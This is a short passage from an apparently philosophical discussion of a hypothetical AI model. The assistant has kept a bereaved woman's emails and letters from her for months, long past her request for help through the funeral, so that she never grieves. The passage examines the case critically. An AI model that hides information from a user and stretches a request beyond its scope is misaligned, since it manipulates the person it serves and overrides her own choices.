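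Her calm in this version is real, and it may be her own response to a manageable week at work. It isn't a response to her mother's death, because the assistant has kept her from having one. Her approval of how well she is coping doesn't change this, since she doesn't know what she is approving of. Someone could find out what she would have felt by telling her what the assistant has been doing, giving her the emails and letting her talk. If she then grieves, the assistant had been keeping her grief from her. If she is still calm months later, she may simply grieve quietly, and the calm would be hers.

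The original Ines asked for help getting through the funeral. Her request covered a few days in spring, so by autumn her situation is much closer to that of the woman who never asked.
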